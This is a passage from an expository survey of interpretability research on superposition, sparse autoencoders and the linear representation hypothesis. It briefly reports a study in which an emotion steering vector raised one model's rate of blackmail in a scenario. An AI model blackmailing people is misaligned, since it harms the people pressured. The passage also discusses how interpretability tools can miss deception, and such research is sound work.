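Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest, much as PCA keeps the top components. With the ReLU, what it stores depends on how sparse the inputs are. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when the inputs were dense, and placed them at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

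A network can store two sparse features in one dimension instead of two with almost no loss of accuracy. One feature lies at +1 on a line and the other at −1. If only one is active, the other's value is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network reconstructs the input perfectly. If both are fully active, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. Both are active in a quarter of inputs at 50% sparsity, but in only one in 10,000 at 99%.

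### The pentagon

Five features, A to E, can be represented in a plane by directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. If only A is active, at strength 1, the readouts are the cosines of their angles from A: 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative readouts for C and D to zero, and adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes those for B and E as well.

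The bias also lowers A's own readout to 0.69, but longer vectors can correct this. With vectors of length 1.20, the inner products grow by a factor of 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then gives readouts of exactly 1 for A and 0 for its neighbours. Readouts of weak signals are still too low, with A at strength 0.5 giving only 0.28. Elhage and colleagues' trained networks combined a slight negative bias with longer vectors.

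If A and B are active together, each has a value of 1.31 before the bias and the other three features have negative values, so the network identifies the active features correctly. If A and C are active together, each has a value of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while B, which lies between them, has a value of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After a bias of −0.31, the network's output wrongly shows B as active and A and C as inactive. The encoding works only because non-adjacent features like A and C are rarely active together.

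PCA cannot recover any of the five features. Suppose they are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\cos^2(\theta-72^\circ k) = \sigma^2\Big[\tfrac52+\tfrac12\sum_{k=0}^{4}\cos(2\theta-144^\circ k)\Big] = \tfrac52\,\sigma^2 .$$

The last sum is zero because five evenly spaced arrows cancel. The variance is therefore the same in every direction, so on a finite sample, PCA returns whichever direction happens to vary slightly more than the others. Even if that direction were A's, A would contribute only 1/2.5, or 40%, of the variance along it.

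In this small case, a person could still find the features by eye. A scatter plot of the two dimensions loses no information, and when the features are rarely active together, most points lie on five spokes. PCA doesn't reveal the spokes because it uses only variances and covariances, which don't show that the features are sparse.

### Two axes out of thousands

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 100,000 features in random directions, and 50 of them are active on a typical token, each at strength 1. The layer has plenty of room for them because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. When a given feature is active, the inner product of the activation vector and the feature's direction is 1, give or take about √50/64 = 0.11. A probe using that direction could therefore read the feature easily.

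The feature accounts for only about 4% of the variance along its own direction. The other 99,999 features have an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 with it, so together they contribute 24 times as much variance. PCA is therefore no more likely to pick this direction than any other.

Each axis of a two-dimensional plot of this layer then combines small contributions from all 100,000 features. Two tokens with no active features in common can appear at the same point. A plot with no visible structure is therefore not evidence that a feature is missing, though a projection onto a probe's direction can still be accurate for the feature that the probe detects.

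### Features that occur together

With 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms, in separate perpendicular subspaces. They suspected that these shapes were partly specific to the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, supports this. A different training objective can produce one large block of overlapping features, and correlated data can produce clusters and cycles.

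Real features are correlated. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, the network placed features that occurred together at right angles if it had enough dimensions, and side by side otherwise. When features were active more often, it merged such a pair into its principal component. It placed features that never occurred together opposite each other.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026). Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. They found that overlap can help when words often appear together, as when "December" adds to the readout for "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words made the network's readout of it more accurate than the word alone would have.

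The month words formed a circle, as Karkada and colleagues' theory of co-occurrence would predict. A linear decoder without a ReLU explained 98% of the variance in which months were present, so this overlap does not depend on filtering by a ReLU. The proportion of words that needed the ReLU varied with word frequency. In one network, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

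Some of this structure reflects a shortage of dimensions. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the directions representing the months moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle disappeared. Clusters of related words also faded, but returned when the team added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The team judged the clusters from UMAP plots, so it is hard to say how distinct they were.

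A similar-looking shape can also arise because the network computes with the plotted quantities. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using data in which every pair of cities co-occurred equally often. The network's vectors still contained a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the team kept only the coordinates, and to 22% when it removed them.

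Correlations in the inputs also make the geometry more consistent across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks to store 30 classes in 10 dimensions and compared their tables of cosines between classes. The average correlation between networks' tables was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 for inputs with correlations across all classes. If features are independent, which ones overlap mostly varies by chance from one training run to the next.

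Overlap can therefore carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which "rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one subspace, and "heads" and "tails" share another, perpendicular to it. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions, and listing these five separately would lose the grouping.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

SAEs are the main tool for undoing superposition because they exploit the sparsity that PCA ignores. But they are trained only to reconstruct their input accurately and to keep few latents active, and neither goal requires each latent to match one feature.

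Some of the activation is always missing from the reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Increasing the dictionary size 128-fold, from 768 latents to 98,304, reduced the mean squared error by 58%, from 2.72 to 1.14. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions, the smallest SAE preserved 91.5% of the predictive performance that is lost when the layer is zeroed, and the largest preserved 98%.

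To find out what smaller SAEs lacked, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into them. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE, and adding latents of this kind usually improved the reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had no latent, not even a coarser one.

Other latents in larger dictionaries subdivide or combine what smaller ones already contain. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l". They consider such splitting fairly harmless, because an analyst can spot both halves. Combination is harder to interpret. Six latents can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one active, so training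 for sparsity favours it even though it has no latent for "blue".

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are combinations of other features by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary directions, so they do not fully capture the original latents.

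### Absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on inputs where its apparent meaning applies. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to features that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" always starts with "S", so a clean dictionary would represent it with two active latents, "starts with S" and "short", each at strength 1. If the two directions are perpendicular, a single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, which reduces both the number of active latents and their total strength. The SAE's representation is therefore sparsest when the "starts with S" latent is inactive on this word.

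In a toy dataset with four independent features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four exactly. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other features.

They then found it in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with "S" and was fairly accurate, but it did not respond to "short". A latent for the word "short" responded instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for initial "S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main latent, so it supplied a similar amount of the "S" direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for "S" as the first letter, but had little effect if the team had already removed the "S" component from the latent's direction.

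Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. None of the first-letter latents matched an ordinary linear probe on average. Someone who reads only the texts that activate a latent will not notice the cases it misses, because every example they see fits. These misses matter most if the latent is meant to detect something like deception.

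### Different seeds, different dictionaries

The random weights an SAE starts training from affect which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the latents of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

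Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of a given SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so they were not obviously meaningless. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, which is evidence against the idea that a big enough SAE would converge on one true list. An older type of SAE, trained with a penalty on total activation, shared a larger fraction across seeds than the newer TopK type, which allows a fixed number of active latents.

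Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found latents more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The results probably differ partly because the dictionary was smaller and the matching standard was looser, comparing only the directions that latents write to.

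The unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

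Individual unstable latents did not reappear from run to run, but together they covered a similar part of the space each time. This would be expected if training found the same subspace in every run but produced different axes within it, as happened with the team's SAEs in a synthetic test with known features. In GPT-2, however, the subspace takes up roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so some of the overlap between runs would occur by chance.

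### Why the best compression can mix concepts

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that better training cannot cure all of these problems. They treat an SAE as a compression scheme with a rate (the average number of active latents) and a distortion (the mean squared error). They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how much latents mix concepts. They compute it as one minus a latent's largest squared cosine with any true concept, averaged over latents. A latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts scores 0.5.

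To illustrate the conflict, suppose that 8% of texts mention both thunder and lightning, 1% mention only thunder, 2% only lightning, and 10% only chess. Each concept has a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the other two, and the dictionary has room for two latents.

| Dictionary | Distortion | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| lightning; chess | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| thunder; chess | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| thunder; lightning | 0.10 | 0.19 |
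| thunder + lightning; chess | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The mixed dictionary is both the most accurate and the sparsest. In the clean dictionaries, distortion and rate always add up to 0.29, the average number of concepts per text, because each concept present adds either one active latent or one unit of error. Mencattini and colleagues prove this for clean dictionaries in general. The sum is lower for the mixed dictionary because a single mixed latent can represent two concepts at once.

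They also derive that, with two latents for three concepts, replacing a lightning latent with one that combines lightning and thunder lowers the error whenever lightning occurs more often with thunder than without it. This condition depends on how often the concepts occur together rather than on their correlation, so two very common concepts can meet it even if they are independent.

With a third latent, a clean dictionary could represent all three concepts perfectly. But if only one latent can be active at a time, the dictionary still misses one concept in the 8% of texts that contain both thunder and lightning. Replacing its thunder latent with a "thunder + lightning" latent cuts the error from 0.08 to 0.01. This resembles absorption, because the lightning latent is now inactive whenever thunder is also present.

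These formulas assume that concepts are perpendicular, which rules out the superposition that SAEs are supposed to undo. They also assume that latents add whole concepts together. The team also trained SAEs on 20 synthetic concepts in six dimensions and found the same tradeoff. Their most general theorem, which needs none of these assumptions, is that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion. But this follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not show how much a stricter limit would worsen either one in a language model.

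In real models nobody knows the true concepts, so researchers rely on substitute measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues checked whether nine common measures worsen as SAEs become sparser and more accurate. None clearly did, and a score based on language-model descriptions improved in 89% of comparisons. This result is only suggestive, because the theorem is about the best possible SAEs, and a trained SAE that beats another on both rate and distortion may just have been trained better.

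### Curved families of features

Representations of months, years and temperatures often lie along curves in activation space, which a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two clean ways to approximate such a curve. A few latents can span the flat subspace that contains the whole curve, or many latents can each cover one stretch of it.

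Five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B spread each curve over more latents than its subspace has dimensions, with considerable redundancy. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others indicated the decade. The reconstructions preserve each curve, but no single latent or label shows it.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that this accounts for much of the criticism of SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds could divide the same curve in different but equally good ways. Pushing an activation along one latent's direction would move it off the curve, which might explain why steering a model with single latents is unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, and the synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the first. But some families may be less continuous than they look in a plot. The weekdays in Llama, for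 example, turned out to be seven separate clusters.

The team also compared ways of finding the latents that belong to one family. For colours, weekdays and temperatures, grouping latents by how often they were active together worked well, but grouping them by similar direction worked badly. Engels and colleagues had searched for rings by grouping latents with similar directions, so they may have missed some. The team's comparison used only three latents per family.

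### Using an imperfect dictionary

Most of these critics still consider SAEs useful. Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's latents a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. A decomposition can be useful even if others are possible, and the practical question is whether its latents identify things that affect the model's output.

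Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, provide some of the best evidence that many sparse autoencoder latents affect a model's predictions. Using the weights alone, they looked for latents that promote a coherent set of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They then set these latents to zero while running Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. As a control, they removed other latents of matched size that were active at the same position. Removing the chosen latents changed the predicted word's score more than removing the controls in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

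Only 24–26% of latents in the two Gemma 2 models passed the test for coherent words, a share that depends on where Liu and Deng set their thresholds. Some of the others may direct the model's attention between tokens, which a list of promoted words would not show. But an analyst who assumes that every latent stands for a concept will often be wrong. A readable description doesn't show that a latent stands for a concept, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights also yield plausible descriptions.

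SAEs have also had practical successes. Bhalla and colleagues cite teams that used them to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data. In such work, latents only need to give people hypotheses they can check by other means, so a missing or mixed latent can make them overlook something but doesn't invalidate what they find.

The same flaws matter much more when the claim is that a model lacks some property. An SAE may have no latent for deception because the dictionary was too small, because of the random seed, or because more specific latents absorbed it. Training several SAEs with different seeds helps with the second problem. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and built a new SAE from them that reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But absorption follows from the training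 objective, so it can recur in every run, and even a latent that reappears each time may fail to activate on the same inputs.

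## Spatial metaphors: space, direction, region and circuit

An SAE's dictionary is a list of directions, and the conclusions people draw from it depend on what they think a direction is. "Direction", like "space", "region" and "circuit", has an exact mathematical meaning, but it also has everyday associations that may not hold for a network.

### Space and similarity

Strictly, saying that activation vectors lie in a space means that we can add them together and multiply them by numbers. Lengths, distances and angles also require an inner product, which the analyst has to choose. Most people use the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and then take closeness to mean similarity.

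At a language model's output, this choice is partly arbitrary. The model scores each possible next token $y$ by $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, where $\lambda(x)$ is a vector for the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can multiply every token vector by any invertible matrix $A$ and every text vector by $A^{-\top}$ without changing the predictions, because

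$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1}A\,\gamma = \lambda^\top\gamma .$$

Suppose a model scores each token by the dot product of the token's vector and a text vector. Two tokens have the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a text vector of (2, 3) gives them scores of 5 and −1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every token vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every text vector by 10, the tokens move to (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the text vector becomes (0.2, 3). The scores are still 5 and −1, so the model predicts the same words. But the cosine between the two tokens has risen from 0 to 0.98, which makes them look almost identical instead of unrelated.

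*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) groups common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear change preserves the number of dimensions a set of vectors spans. Only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling preserve cosines and principal components, and uniform scaling changes distances.

The same freedom exists inside a transformer's attention layers, which compare tokens by taking inner products of "query" and "key" vectors. One can transform the queries and compensate in the keys, which can change the cosines between keys without changing the model's function. Yao and colleagues therefore object to a paper that used these cosines to explain a memory-saving method. Their objection doesn't apply to cosines in the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output, because this transformation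 doesn't change that vector.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the geometry of those weights is a fact, but say that an analyst must show that the geometry recurs across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. The familiar inner product may also be special in some way. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under this inner product, although the training objective doesn't single it out. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) instead chooses an inner product that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, though others dispute how much one can conclude from the resulting right angles.

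Distance is symmetric whichever inner product defines it, so it cannot express a one-way relation, such as the fact that every tree is a graph but most graphs are not trees. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts by averaging a model's activations on texts about each concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The vectors reflected how close two structures are in a graph of definitions, but not which one includes the other. Word statistics from the same texts captured closeness at least as well. Yet a probe could tell from the activations whether an object was an instance of a structure, so the activations contained information about a one-way relation that the concept vectors did not capture.

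### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A direction is a vector with its length ignored. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) defines the position of an activation $h$ along a direction as $u^\top(h-h_0)$, where $u$ is the unit vector in that direction and $h_0$ is a baseline. The analyst sets the zero point of this scale by choosing the baseline.

Researchers use the word for two kinds of object. A probe's weights read a property from an activation, while a steering vector is a displacement that someone adds to the activation to change the output. Software stores both as lists of the same length, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose that

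$$h = c\,(1,0) + s\,(1,1),$$

where $c$ is the strength of a concept and $s$ the strength of something else, such as formality. Adding (1, 0) raises $c$ and leaves $s$ alone. But a probe for $c$ has to ignore the vector (1, 1), so its weights must be (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the steering vector. Anyone who steers with the probe's weights adds 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), which raises $c$ by 2 and lowers $s$ by 1.

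In Gangloff's experiments, the directions for reading and steering differed much more. Gangloff compared each concept vector with the direction that most strongly raises the model's score for the concept's name. For mathematical concepts in two models, the cosines lay between −0.08 and 0.11, with medians of 0.01 and 0.02. For emotions, they averaged 0.06 and 0.09, so those directions were also nearly perpendicular on average.

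"Direction" also suggests that the two ends of a line stand for opposites. This fits male and female, but the concept "animal" has no natural opposite, as Park et al. point out in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, the opposite end of a feature's line often represented an unrelated feature.

### Regions and circuits

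A region is a set of points, and a language model's output layer gives an exact example. The text vectors for which "cat" scores higher than "dog" lie on one side of a flat boundary. The vectors for which "cat" scores higher than every other token therefore form a region with flat sides. Park et al. represent categories by a similar shape, a polytope, which consists of all the weighted averages of a few corner points.

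Crossing a region's boundary may change the model's output very little, although the word "region" suggests that membership is all or nothing. If the top logit is 0.1 higher than the second and all others are far behind, the probabilities of the top two tokens, say "cat" and "dog", are 52.5% and 47.5%. Parts of a region may also be empty, because there may be no text that produces an activation halfway between two of its corners. "Region" fits better where activations form separate clusters, as Llama's activations for weekdays did after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding text.

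In the circuit metaphor, the network is a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads or latents, and whose links carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of the graph that accounts for some behaviour. Most parts of an electronic circuit have few connections and a fixed function, whereas each block in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, from which every later block takes its input. A model with 32 layers of two blocks each has 2,016 possible direct links between blocks, and a circuit diagram omits nearly all of them because they seem to matter little for the task being studied.

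A component's role may also vary. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes latents in small Pythia models that appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Across the whole dataset, the texts that activated them most suggested a more specific role. Smith concludes that a component's meaning is its use in the network, which can differ between contexts. Gangloff cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which small networks learned different algorithms for modular addition depending on the random seed, so a circuit found in one network may not describe how others perform the same task.

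Researchers sometimes speak of "carving" a network "at its joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects that this assumes there is a single natural way to divide it. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the one true level. The paper would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so the choice depends partly on the researcher's goals.

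### Two senses of "feature"

The word "feature" lets people switch between describing a network's internal geometry and describing the world outside, though the word itself is not spatial. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (Williams, 2024) collects examples from well-known papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which makes features parts of the network. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red, but sometimes applied it to neurons or directions.

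Philosophers separate the two senses by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. In a network, the vehicle is an activation pattern or direction, and its content might be a dog's head. Asking whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy things is a question about content, while asking whether it does so with one neuron or a combination of many is about vehicles.

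Because SAEs can split or mix contents, the number of latents does not measure how many things the model can represent. A commenter on Williams's post thought another distinction was harder to keep clear, between features that researchers find through statistical patterns in the activations and those they find through their effect on the whole computation. SAEs are trained to find only the statistical patterns.

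### The argument from directions

Together, these words suggest an argument that people rarely state in full:

1. The model represents concept C.
2. C corresponds to one direction in activation space.
3. Moving an activation along that direction changes only C.
4. A list of directions is therefore a list of the model's concepts.

If this were right, one could check a model for safety by searching the list for anything dangerous. Smith finds versions of this plan, known as "enumerative safety", in several influential papers, including Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition.

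The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions. Smith distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. The "strong feature hypothesis" combines the strong version with the claim that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. Smith considers the weak version well supported and both stronger claims probably false, but allows that few researchers may hold the stronger claims explicitly.

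One problem is that a system can act on knowledge it does not store as a separate item. Smith borrows this point from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search found better positions after it. The program represents its decision but may not represent the reasons anywhere. Nor can a system represent everything it knows explicitly. If a program finds legal moves by consulting an internal chessboard, it still has to work out which moves are legal on that board.

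In the comments, a reader doubted that current techniques could tell whether the strong hypothesis was false or was true but involved features people cannot understand. Smith answered that a structure would count as evidence against the hypothesis if it had a clear function in the computation but did not fit the description in terms of directions. Another commenter suggested that a transformer's feed-forward blocks were an obvious example. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that work on superposition had encouraged people to explain these blocks as operations on directions too.

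Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Weekdays and months, for example, form rings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists other exceptions, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. It also shows how much results depend on the researcher's choice of concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers probed for "my" and "your" pieces instead. From the black-and-white result alone, they might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

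### King and queen

The best-known example of a concept as a direction comes from word embeddings, where king − man + woman is close to queen. The difference queen − king can be read as a gender direction, but as Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, it also fits a change from words starting with "k" to words starting with "q", and a move from one playing card to the next one down. The vector alone does not show which of these it represents.

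Averaging over more word pairs gives a better estimate of a gender direction. Suppose queen − king is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, for gender, initial letter and card rank. Its cosine with the gender part is then $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58. Averaging the differences for 25 pairs that share the gender part and have unrelated leftovers of the same size shrinks the leftovers to a fifth of their length and raises the cosine to 0.96. But averaging does not remove other differences that all the pairs share. In pairs such as host–hostess and lion–lioness, the feminine word is always longer, so the average will include anything the model represents about word length.

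Other geometric descriptions fit the same data. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that a single rotation (with reflection) could take king near queen and man near woman. Rotations solved analogies almost as accurately as adding a vector, and more general linear maps did better than either. So even if adding a vector fits the data well, that doesn't show that a network relates the words by moving along a line.

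A word embedding can also solve an analogy without capturing every distinction the analogy depends on. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) works through an idealized case in which four words differ only in royalty and gender. An embedding with too few components keeps royalty but loses gender, so king and queen occupy the same point and solve the analogy equally well. Real embeddings are less tidy. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75% on an early analogy test but below 30% on a larger one.

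### Changing only one concept

Park and colleagues define "changes only C" exactly. Adding the vector for C must make C more likely without changing the probabilities of concepts that can vary independently of it. For instance, the gender and language of a model's output can vary independently, so adding a vector that shifts "king" towards "queen" should not make French more or less likely than English.

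Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. A component along one adds nothing to an inner product with the other, but *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* stresses that perpendicularity provides no further independence. Later layers are nonlinear and can still combine the two. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory behind Park and colleagues' definition applies to the last layer, but most experiments find steering and linear probes most effective in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

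In Gangloff's steering experiments on one model, adding the vector for a broader mathematical concept to texts about a narrower one had the intended effect on the activations only when the push was between 0.36 and 0.55 times the length of a typical activation. Larger pushes made the text incoherent, so they changed far more than the intended concept. Within the range, use of the broader concept's name rose from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 times per 100 words, but a language model used as a judge detected no increase in how much the texts were about the concept. On unrelated prompts, the name hardly ever appeared.

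Emotions seem easier to steer. Gangloff cites a study by Sofroniew and colleagues in which an emotion vector of only 0.05 on a similar scale raised a model's rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72%. The models and measurements differ, so the comparison is rough.

### From directions to a list of concepts

Even a complete list of directions could leave out how the concepts fit together. Suppose a model represented a picture by adding one vector for each of red, blue, square and circle. A red square with a blue circle would have the same sum as a blue square with a red circle. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) worry more generally about treating representations as a "bag of features", since most computer programs use more intricate data structures. A model that can tell the two pictures apart must represent the pairing somehow. It may use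 further directions to do so, but a reader of the list would still have to know how the directions work together.

Some entries might also mean nothing outside the computation. Smith gives the example of a program's loop counter, which has a precise job but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A longer list also does not necessarily bring more understanding. Smith compares this to a Borges story in which Funes gives every number its own name and so loses the system that makes numbers useful.

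In a later comment, Smith wrote that the post should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". Lee and colleagues agree that counterexamples refute the strong linear representation hypothesis, but they object that defenders of the weak one can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some" features it covers. By December 2025, Google Scholar listed 612 papers that used the hypothesis's name, 447 of them from that year, and many assumed it to justify a linear method. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset, and to specify whether the model uses the information or merely contains it.

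### Biological and mental vocabulary

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe abilities the programmer only hopes the program will have. He suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still found it impressive. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's writing on reasoning models brought the phrase back into use in 2025 and 2026.

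Critics now make similar complaints about biological and mental terms. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that "neuron", from biology, and "vector", from physics, encouraged researchers to assume that individual positions in an activation vector mean something. This criticism seems more justified for "neuron" than for "vector", since the mathematical definition of a vector gives no coordinate a special status. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Ibrahim and Cheng, which found that anthropomorphic sentences were becoming more common in computer science abstracts, and warns that such language may narrow the approaches researchers consider.

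In lie detection research, the wording of a claim affects what evidence it needs. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, which trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Lying is usually defined as stating something that contradicts one's belief, and a belief has to influence behaviour. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes often relied on features that correlated with truth in the training set but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and showed that moving activations along a "truth direction" made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. These results would still stand if the direction were renamed "direction G0034", but the claim that the model knows it is lying would need further evidence.

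### The case for the metaphors

Attributing mental states to a system can help people predict its behaviour even if they know little about how it works. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a bird will fly away because it "knows" a cat is coming. Spatial metaphors can be useful in the same way. "One concept, one direction" was precise enough for Engels and colleagues to test, and they found the weekday rings.

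There are also reasons to expect many linear directions. A network's layers begin by computing weighted sums, so a later layer can read a property directly if it varies along a line. A commenter on Smith's post added that wherever a model makes a decision with a flat boundary, a single direction lies perpendicular to it. Linearity is also more robust than angles and distances, because an invertible linear map can change those but keeps straight lines straight. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, if one model has such a linear property, every model with the same output probabilities has it too.

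Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear representations of sentiment, political leaning, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. A Fields Institute talk abstract, *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis for steering and monitoring LLMs*, describes guiding models towards "almost any desired concept" by adding fixed vectors. Gangloff's results for mathematics suggest that this claim is too broad, at least for vectors made by averaging. One of Smith's commenters also reported that many concepts steered poorly in a large evaluation, and took this as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis.

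Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend the biological comparison too, arguing that researchers should study complex networks much as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into functional parts, locating those parts and experimenting on them. Their example is the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted the mistake. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and let them predict similar ones.

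## What a feature's label does and does not say

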